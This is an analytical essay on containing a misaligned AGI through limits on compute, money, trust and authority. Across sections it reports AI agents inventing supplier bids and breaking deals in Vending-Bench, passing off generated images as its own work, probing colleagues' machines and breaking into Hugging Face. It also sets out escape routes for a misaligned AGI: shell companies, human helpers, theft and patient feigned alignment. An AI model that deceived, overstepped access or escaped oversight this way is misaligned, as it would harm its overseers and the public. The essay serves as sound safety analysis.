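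The scarcity of chips helps in a similar way. A model that needs 36 H200s can run in fairly few places, and nearly all of them are data centres whose staff notice when expensive hardware is busy. Air and colleagues accept that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. But that fraction is growing, and the models that can replicate are getting smaller.

Cloud companies could also check who their customers are. A firm that rents out thousands of chips can reasonably require company records and a named contact, and it can cut off customers that turn out to be fictitious. Such checks are weaker against small orders, stolen identities and people who knowingly rent on an AI's behalf. Karnofsky expects an AI to have human allies rent servers for it, since a server in a person's name would look like any other.

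### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR's 2024 analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, considers these obstacles together. It concerns AI agents that nobody controls, which obtain their own compute and avoid shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to the number of such agents becoming very large. For instance, they could use shell companies to get past simple identity checks, or buy gaming graphics cards from ordinary shops. METR also concluded that the authorities would struggle to shut down agents spread across many small, concealed groups of machines.

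This was an argument about what might happen, not a measurement. "No decisive barrier" is a modest finding, because each obstacle could still stop or slow many attempts. The two conclusions are also in tension, since agents that stay small would be the hardest to find.

Companies have given replication less weight in deciding what to release. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then only as a checkpoint, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in the 2026 version. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. A model could therefore become considerably better at copying itself without its developer having to change anything.

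A limit on one company's server also doesn't restrict anyone else's computers. Karnofsky imagines a cautious world that allows human-level AI only a tiny share of its computing power. Most of the remaining hardware would then be available to any AI that got loose, with few other AIs competing for it. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom Cold Takes quotes, calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If the company's AGI has only eight chips but can get a copy of itself out, the compute it could eventually use depends on how well other people secure their hardware.

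## Money: spending limits and what an AI can earn or steal

An AGI that can't break into other people's computers could still rent them if it had the money. A spending cap, like the company's $5,000 a month, limits only what leaves one account, so it doesn't cover money that the AGI earns or steals and keeps elsewhere.

### What a spending cap stops

Spending caps are good at containing mistakes. Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents run real businesses to see what goes wrong, gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. The budget limited how much money Mona could waste on such orders.

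Ordinary companies cap AI spending for the same reason. Fortune (2026) describes a firm that sends an alert when spending passes a monthly threshold and plans to keep administrative staff off the most advanced models.

A spending cap would stop a misaligned AGI from spending $50,000 of the company's money on servers, but not from making ten useful purchases of $500 each. It also would not help if the AGI persuaded a contractor to sell its designs online and hold the proceeds for it, because that money would not pass through the operator's budget.

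Anthropic used a stricter rule for the office shop that its model Claude runs. The agent could create payment links to charge customers, but it could not pay for anything and had to ask a person to make each purchase. The rule covers spending from the shop's income as well as from its original budget, as long as customers pay into an account that people control.

### What it takes to earn

To earn money, an AI needs something to sell, a buyer, a way to receive payment, and an account or a person to hold the money. Agents can already do some of this. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real goods for the company's staff, haggling and closing deals without asking for approval. But the staff owned the goods, and Anthropic had set up the market.

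People also supplied what the agent lacked when Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI called Luna. The founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a corporate credit card, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, a phone, banking and a web browser so that anyone can have them run a business. An AI may therefore get a bank account simply because a customer thinks it would help their business.

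### Shops, cafés and vending machines

The best-documented trial of an AI in business is *Project Vend* (2025), which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

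The second phase used newer models and better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80% but approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

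The shop still depended on people to deliver the goods, stack the shelves and get the agents out of trouble, such as a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which American law has banned since 1958. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. A misaligned AGI might not have that weakness.

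*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the machine much better than the AI does. But the company's larger ventures have gone badly. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that in April Luna, the AI managing the shop, predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

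The café had similar trouble. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and that on many of those days Mona's own running costs matched or exceeded the takings. Cafés fail under human managers too, and two businesses are a small sample. But an AI manager, unlike a human one, costs more to run on days that require more thinking.

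Simulations avoid the need to stack shelves. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and the score is the agent's final bank balance. Claude Opus 5 set a record in a competitive run this summer with an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

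One of its rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These agents were much less nice than the one in Anthropic's office. Their dishonesty may have helped them in a simulation with no police or courts, but it could be expensive in a real town.

### Freelance work and trading

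Freelance work suits an AI better than running a café because both the work and the payment can be digital. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in late 2025. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%.

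The professionals charged an average of $632.60 per project and a median of $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. If a client pays only for acceptable work, an agent's expected income per project is its success rate multiplied by the price. For Fable 5 at the average price, this is

0.158 × $632.60 ≈ $100

The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, so it would lose about $50 on each if it used the whole budget. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 8.3% of the time, but it would earn about $53 per project on a budget of $50. On paper, today's agents are therefore close to covering their running costs. This assumes they do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which is reasonable because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer.

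An agent might also collect payment for bad work. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made by an image generator instead of one made from its own malformed 3D model. An AI judge that the testers tried accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.3%. Clients who checked work as carelessly as the AI judge would nearly triple the agent's income until they noticed the bad work.

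Real freelancing is harder than the test in other ways. The index leaves out projects that require contact with clients, and the agents didn't have to find clients. An agent that disappointed more than four in five clients would also soon have terrible reviews. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that even a high score on such tasks wouldn't show that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

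Better models won't necessarily make freelancing more profitable either. If Fable 5 can do a job for $150, a client has little reason to pay an AI freelancer $632.60 when they could rent the model themselves. Competition should push the price of such work down towards the cost of computing.

An AI can trade without any clients. In October 2025 a company called Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. After about two and a half weeks, the best had gained roughly 22% and another about 5%, while the other four had lost between 30% and 63%. The trial was too short to separate skill from luck, and the models are now more than a year old, but it does show that an AI with little money can lose much of it by trading.

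### Whether an agent could pay its own rent

An AGI that escaped its developers would have to pay for its own computers. If it needed a server with eight advanced chips, and the server cost $500 a day to rent, it would need $182,500 a year just to keep running.

| Venture | Result | Rough amount per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm café, April to May 2026 | $5,700 in sales | $200–300 in sales, before costs |
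| San Francisco shop, April to September 2026 | Funds fell from $100,000 to $60,000 | A loss of about $250 |
| Anthropic's office shop, one very good day | $408.75 in sales | $408.75 in sales, before costs |
| Claude Opus 5 in Vending-Bench | $11,182 after a simulated year | At most $31 |

None of these would pay the rent. The $31 might cover a single older chip, but a model small enough to run on one would be much less capable than Claude Opus 5.

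Freelancing comes closer. If the AGI succeeded as often as Fable 5 and earned the average price per project, it would need to attempt about five projects a day, and clients would accept 0.8 a day on average. At the median price of $200, it would need to attempt about 16 a day. A large server can run dozens of agents at once, so finding that many clients would probably be harder than doing the work.

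An AGI that earns only enough to cover its rent has no money left to expand. Suppose it earned $600 a day, spent $500 of that on rent, and had to pay for each new server a month in advance. At $100 a day, it would take 150 days to save the $15,000 for a second server. It would then need twice as many customers.

### Truth Terminal

The most famous case of an AI getting rich is from 2024. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, trained a chatbot called Truth Terminal and gave it an account on X. It wrote strange and often obscene posts about a religion based on an old internet joke, and asked for money so it could escape. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin.

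In October 2024 an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, named after the joke. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, and admirers sent Truth Terminal some of their own. Speculators drove GOAT's total value above $1 billion for a time, which made Truth Terminal's share worth millions of dollars on paper.

The AI contributed only posts that people found funny. Ayrey oversaw the posts and controlled the wallet, a stranger created the coin, and speculators supplied the money. The case shows that an AI can convert attention into money very quickly if people want to help. It also involved rare luck, since most of the AI-themed coins that followed soon became nearly worthless.

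### Theft and fraud

Crime brings in much more money than running a café. The FBI received reports of about $4.2 billion in losses from internet crime in 2020, and $16.6 billion in 2024. These totals don't separate out crimes that involved AI, and as far as anyone knows, humans committed nearly all of the reported crimes. The average loss in 2024 was about $19,000 per complaint, enough to pay for the AGI's server for 38 days.

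An AGI's starting budget would be irrelevant if it could carry out a theft as large as the biggest ones people have managed. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. An AGI that started with $5,000 would have to double its money about 18 times to earn that much honestly.

Some evidence suggests that AI could steal at a profit. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested models on simulated copies of 2,849 recently launched cryptocurrency programs. GPT-5 found flaws that would have let a thief take $3,694, and running it cost $3,476. The profit margin was only 6%, but models have since become much better at finding flaws.

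An AGI that steals money may accumulate it faster than one that earns it by freelancing, but victims report theft, so banks, police and security companies will be looking for the thief. Theft improves the AGI's chances only if the faster growth outweighs the greater risk of detection.

### Banks, helpers and the law

An AGI that obtained money would still have trouble keeping it. Banks have to check a customer's identity before they open an account, and an AI has no identity documents. It also can't legally own anything, so if a bank or court froze an account it was using, the AI would have no standing to object.

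Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification. The large exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money do check their customers' identities, and the companies behind some coins can freeze those coins, but freezing often comes too late. Two months after the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive reported that firms had frozen only about 4% of the stolen money.

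A human helper can get an AI around most of these barriers. The bank checks that the helper is a real person with a real address, but it can't tell whose instructions the helper follows. Ayrey held Truth Terminal's money openly, but an AGI could persuade someone to do the same in secret. A company could also serve as the helper. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may even allow software to control a company with no human members.

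A human helper could steal the AGI's money with little to fear from the courts. The AGI could spread its money among several people or pay them well to stay honest, but both would cost money, and each extra person could report it.

### Whether AIs should own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI's inability to own property, which most people would regard as a safeguard, makes conflict more likely. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations can.

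Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two sides each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose people and AIs can each attack or hold back. With illustrative payoffs, each side gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 2.

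Suppose that peace allows trade worth another 5 to each side over the years, and that any attack ends it. If both sides hold back, each gets 7, while attacking a peaceful partner still gets only 3, so neither side has a reason to strike first. But an AI won't work today for payment next month if anybody can take the payment away, so long-term trade requires property and contracts. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* adds that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict.

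In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1 instead of 0.

The argument also depends on the AI gaining more from trade than from taking everything. This is plausible while an AGI needs people to run its power stations, but less so as it learns to do without human help, which is when a catastrophe would be most likely. An AI that cares only about finishing today's task would also gain nothing from years of trade.

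Contracts with an AI would also be hard to enforce. Corporations obey contracts partly because courts can fine or imprison their directors. It is unclear what a court should do with an AI that breaks a contract, moves its money and leaves behind a hundred copies that each deny responsibility.

The most serious objection is that property rights would remove the barriers that make it hard for an AGI to keep money. A misaligned AGI could legally open an account, rent servers and hire staff, and nobody would have grounds to stop it until it did something worse. Salib and Goldstein could answer that an AGI with honest ways to earn has less reason to steal, and that people can watch a legal account more easily than a secret one. Granting property rights might be a good idea for AGIs whose aims people could accept, but it would be a very bad idea if an AGI were saving money for a takeover.

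### Whether money multiplies yet

AIs do not yet earn more through honest work than they spend. The real shops and cafés run by AIs mostly lose money once the cost of the AI is included, and freelance work only approaches break-even if somebody else finds the clients. Theft could easily bring in more than an AI spends, but there is no well-documented case of an AI stealing money, keeping it and using it to grow.

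This evidence is weak reassurance about AGI because it comes from systems that fail at most of the work professionals do. An AGI as good as those professionals could pay for its $500 server by completing four average projects every five days. Competition would eventually lower the price of that work, but the first AGI would sell its work while clients still paid human rates.

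## Trust and power: persuasion and authority that people hand over

An AGI that can't open a bank account needs somebody to open one for it, and that person has to trust it. Trust can also get an AGI things that money doesn't usually buy, such as an administrator's password or permission to act without asking first.

An AGI can gain people's trust in three ways. It can do good work, so that when the warehouse repair holds up, the operator checks the next one less closely. It can persuade honestly, by giving the operator true reasons to buy a second server. Or it can deceive, by inventing a fault that only a second server would fix. The operator may be unable to tell honest persuasion from deception, and forbidding the AGI from earning trust would also rule out the good work and honest advice the company wants.

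### Why trust is hard to cap

The company can't cap trust the way a bank caps spending, because a spending cap is a number in the bank's computers and trust is in people's heads. The company could tell its operator not to trust the AGI too much, but nobody, including the operator, could measure whether the operator was obeying. The company can only control things that affect trust, such as how many people talk to the AGI, for how long, and how often somebody checks its work. People also tend to relax such rules when repeated checks find nothing wrong.

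A clean record is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. Suppose a company thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned, a 10% chance of being misaligned and careless, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and patient. A careless AGI has a 5% chance of revealing its misalignment on each task, while a patient one behaves perfectly until it has enough authority to stop pretending. After 100 tasks without an incident, the probability that the AGI is careless falls below 0.1%, and the probability that it is aligned rises to 89%. But the probability that it is misaligned and patient also rises, from 10% to 11%, and another thousand tasks without an incident would hardly change the probability of either.

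A patient AGI loses very little by behaving well, and good behaviour is also the best way for it to get more authority. Swindlers use the same strategy when they borrow $10 and repay it promptly before asking for $10,000.

### The AI-box experiments

The best-known test of whether an AI could persuade a guard to release it is a game between two people. In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought they could keep a superhuman AI in sealed hardware and refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a text chat of at least two hours, with a sceptic as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper had not agreed to release him by the end, he would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The gatekeeper agreed to release him in both games.

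Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The AI player may lie, but can't offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs within the story. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out.

The last rule makes the game harder for the AI player than a real escape might be. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine and builds it has not lost. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the AI player designed nanobots, the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers approved them, and the nanobots ended up in the atmosphere. The player thought this would amount to an escape in real life, but it didn't count in the game.

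Yudkowsky won three of his five games. Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* also lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who won often but not always. Later players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper.

These results are poor evidence about real AI systems, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". His rules forbid either player to reveal what happened unless both agree, because he thinks people who knew the winning argument would tell themselves that they could have resisted it. The secrecy also prevents anyone else from judging whether the argument would work on a trained guard, or whether the gatekeeper was really trying. The sample is small, since three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players were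 volunteers, and a gatekeeper who gave in lost little except some pride.

The games are evidence against the claim that no argument could ever make a person open the box, since some of Yudkowsky's opponents had said that about themselves. They could also understate the danger, because the AI in every game was only a person pretending.

### Measured persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested real AI systems in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and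 were paid to research the issues beforehand.

The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
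| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 14 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Coaching let the debaters study the AI's replies and see what it would have written in their place, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

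The fourth experiment used small amounts of real money. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The AI's main advantage was how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

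This suggests that a company could limit trust in its AGI by setting a rule for how much it writes and how fast. In the second experiment, restricting the AI to about 50 words every minute and a half reduced its persuasive effect by roughly 30%. But it was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the company could hardly get a factory plan from its AGI in 50-word messages.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much weaker effects when the persuasion was hidden. They gave 3,160 people a working chatbot for four weeks, then divided them into groups for another eight. For one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, then had one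 conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

Velez and colleagues measured the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed that share by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, although a more sensitive scale detected a small change. The one open conversation changed it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it do so. Its arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Even so, users of the covert chatbot were more likely to find it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

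### An operator who expects persuasion

Neither experiment tested a trained operator who knows that the AI may try to manipulate people. Such an operator could refuse a request without winning the argument, and could ask a colleague before deciding. Someone who becomes more favourable to a policy in a paid survey also risks much less than an operator who could lose their job for breaking a rule.

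Knowing that an argument comes from an AI does not seem to be enough protection against being persuaded by it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as AI-generated made no difference, although most participants believed the labels.

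The weak result for covert persuasion is also less reassuring for the operator than for the public. The chatbot had to wait for a user to mention jobs or money, but the company's AGI and its operator routinely discuss servers, budgets and software. A request for another server would be normal, and the AGI might give excellent reasons for it.

Persuasion fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would protect a decision that people reconsider every year, such as how to vote. It would do less to protect a purchase order, which takes a minute to sign, or a password, which the operator can't take back once the AGI has read it.

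The company could require two people to approve each request. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one, and they decided independently, both would approve it only 1% of the time. But if the same arguments tended to persuade them both, the chance could be close to 10%. It would help if the second person saw only the request and not the AGI's reasons for it. The company could also limit what the operator is able to hand over. An operator who has no key to the network cabinet can't open it, however persuasive the AGI is.

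### Attachment to a retired chatbot

People can also become attached to an AI that has not tried to persuade them of anything. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student complained that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

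*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent the most committed users better than users in general. The campaign continued for months, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026.

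OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some users preferred its conversational style and needed more time to change how they worked. It retired the model from ChatGPT anyway on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes attachment a safety concern. GPT-4o stayed in service six months longer because people liked it. There is no evidence that it was trying to save itself, but an AGI that wanted to keep running could learn from its example. Attachment would matter less in an emergency, when an operator can cut the power before customers have time to organise, than in a case where the evidence against the AGI was unclear and thousands of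 customers were demanding that the company leave it running.

### Withholding the levers of power

Byrnes answers an objection about direct control of dangerous things, such as nuclear weapons. This kind of power is easy to withhold in principle, because a government can ban AI from launching missiles and then inspect the equipment. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

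Such rules are worth having, but they don't limit an AI's influence over the people who hold the controls. If officers relied on an AI to interpret radar signals, a false warning could contribute to a launch even though the AI had no access to the codes. Hitler, Stalin and Cortés also got much of their power from people willing to act for them.

Competition can weaken even clear rules. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

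### Authority that people grant because it pays

Most authority is mundane, such as access to a customer database or permission to issue refunds. Companies grant it because checking every action takes a lot of staff time. If the AGI proposed 300 actions a day and the operator spent two minutes on each, the checks would take ten hours. Approving the most routine 80% in advance would cut this to two hours. After a few months without problems, the operator would probably consider approving the remaining 60 actions in advance too.

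Users have also handed authority to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it used to ask for approval before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some users turned the prompts off.

Users approved 97% of the permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This suggests that many approved out of habit, though it doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic has made a mode with automated checks the default on most of its plans. It reports that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. It also reports that business customers who adopted the mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though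 those customers may already have been more productive.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the change made the agent safer as well as faster. A person who approves almost everything provides little protection, so it is sensible to replace that person with a better check. But people now make fewer of the decisions, and the safeguard is another piece of software.

Individual users loosen the limits they place on AI agents too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people let Claude Code run without manual approval more often as they gained experience with it, a pattern it calls "a steady accumulation of trust". Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. This is a reasonable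 way to supervise a capable assistant that makes honest mistakes, but it works less well against one that makes harmful actions look ordinary.

Agents are also doing more of the programming. Anthropic reports that the share of projects showing signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026.

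### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, AI company leaders argued in public about how much authority people should hand over. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once machines are clearly safer than people, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. Mills quoted an interview in which Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" about "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

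Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Altman's colleague Dean Ball had already criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will increasingly control companies and governments. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

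Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and had mixed views about that. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

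Amodei and Altman therefore agree, at least in public, that AI should not govern. Both of their companies sell agents that complete tasks, though, and a long enough series of tasks can turn into something like governing. For example, if an AI draws up a hospital's waiting list and the doctors follow it every time, the AI is deciding who gets treated first, even though nobody voted to give it that authority.

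Amodei wrote that developers may need to restrict how independently AI builds the next generation of AI, and that some deployments may need to slow down or stop while people adapt to losing their jobs. These limits apply to particular uses, so somebody would have to notice when a company crossed one.

### Whether institutions can refuse

A sceptic can reply that nobody has to hand over authority to an AGI. A bank can require a human signature on every large loan, and a hospital can require a doctor to approve every waiting list.

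Institutions do sometimes refuse. OpenAI gave in to GPT-4o's admirers in August 2025 but overruled them six months later. It also accepted expensive delays to its own research after its agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had newer models to replace GPT-4o, and the delays followed an obvious failure. It would be much harder to take authority away from an AI that ran a company's deliveries well, had no replacement and had apparently done nothing wrong, which is the position a patient AGI would try to reach.

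Competition also makes it harder to refuse automatic approval. If automatic approval lets programmers produce 25% more, a company that insists on manual approval needs five programmers to match a rival's four. A law that applied to both companies would remove this disadvantage. But it would have to specify which decisions people must make, and a company could obey it while its staff approved whatever the AI recommended.

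Refusing also requires people to understand what they are refusing. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. That is speculation, but something similar could happen on a smaller scale. If the company's engineers approved the AGI's repairs for three years without reading them, they might no longer know how to run the warehouse without it. The company could avoid this by keeping some engineers in practice, but it would have to pay them even while the AGI seemed to be working well.

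## Where resource limits still help

Byrnes rejects resource limits as a solution but would impose them anyway. They work quite well against systems that are weak or have bugs, and against misaligned systems that are impatient or bad at hacking. Limits do not solve the hardest problem, which is a capable, misaligned AGI that is working to get round them, but developers will run many of these other systems before and alongside it.

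### What limits are good at

An AI can cause trouble without any plan to gain resources. OpenAI replayed some earlier incidents involving a long-running model with new monitoring in place. In one case, the model found that something it had been using was missing and began to explore other machines for no good reason, including some that belonged to other employees. The monitoring missed this behavior, which OpenAI judged minor. The model still failed to get into the other employees' machines, so something other than the monitoring kept it out. Narrow permissions are a suitable safeguard for an agent like this, which moves on when it is denied access.

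Limits also reduce the damage from mistakes. Suppose the company lets its AGI pay refunds, and a bug makes it pay everyone ten times what they are owed. If 400 customers are each owed $50, it will pay out $200,000 instead of $20,000. A cap of $25,000 on each day's total would stop the payments after 50 customers, and would work just as well if the AGI were overpaying on purpose. A cap of $500 on each refund would not help, because every wrong refund is exactly $500.

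Leaving out a limit can harm people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 runs affected real people or organisations in AISI's tests of one Claude model with internet access switched on.

A limit can also force a misaligned AGI to do something noticeable. With an open internet connection, it could rent a server without attracting attention. Behind a filtered network, it would have to attack the filter or persuade somebody to open it. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its AGI is misaligned. Suppose also that in any month, a misaligned AGI has a 20% chance of trying to get past the filter, and an aligned one has a 0.1% chance of doing something similar by accident. If the company catches an attempt, the probability that the AGI is misaligned rises from 1% to about 67%, which is a good reason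 to stop and investigate.

This alarm is much less useful if well-meaning models often work around restrictions, as several did in 2026. If an aligned AGI had a 5% chance of trying to bypass a restriction, the same attempt would raise the probability that the AGI is misaligned to only about 4%, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Training models to stop when they meet a restriction therefore makes the restriction more valuable.

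Finally, limits give people time to think. Suppose an engineer finds an odd invoice and isn't sure whether it was a mistake. If a cap on outgoing data means the AGI would need 100 days to copy itself out, the engineer can spend a week finding out. If the AGI could leave in two hours, the company would have to shut it down on suspicion alone, and might well decide not to.

### Defence in depth in numbers

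A resource limit doesn't have to work alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain defence in depth with a common picture of safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

Suppose the company has a sandbox, a monitor and an operator who approves each action, and each fails against 10% of dangerous attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

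0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures share a cause, such as a stolen administrator password that opens the sandbox, turns off the monitor and forges the operator's approval. This happens in 2% of attempts, and then everything fails. In the other 98%, each safeguard fails independently about 8.2% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is now

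0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2%, which is twenty times worse. The table shows what the company could do about it.

| Safeguards | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| The original three, with the shared cause | 2.05% |
| The same three, with every other flaw removed | 2.00% |
| The original three and a fourth that the password also defeats | 2.00% |
| The original three and an unrelated fourth that fails half the time | 1.03% |
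| The original three and an unrelated fourth that fails 10% of the time | 0.21% |

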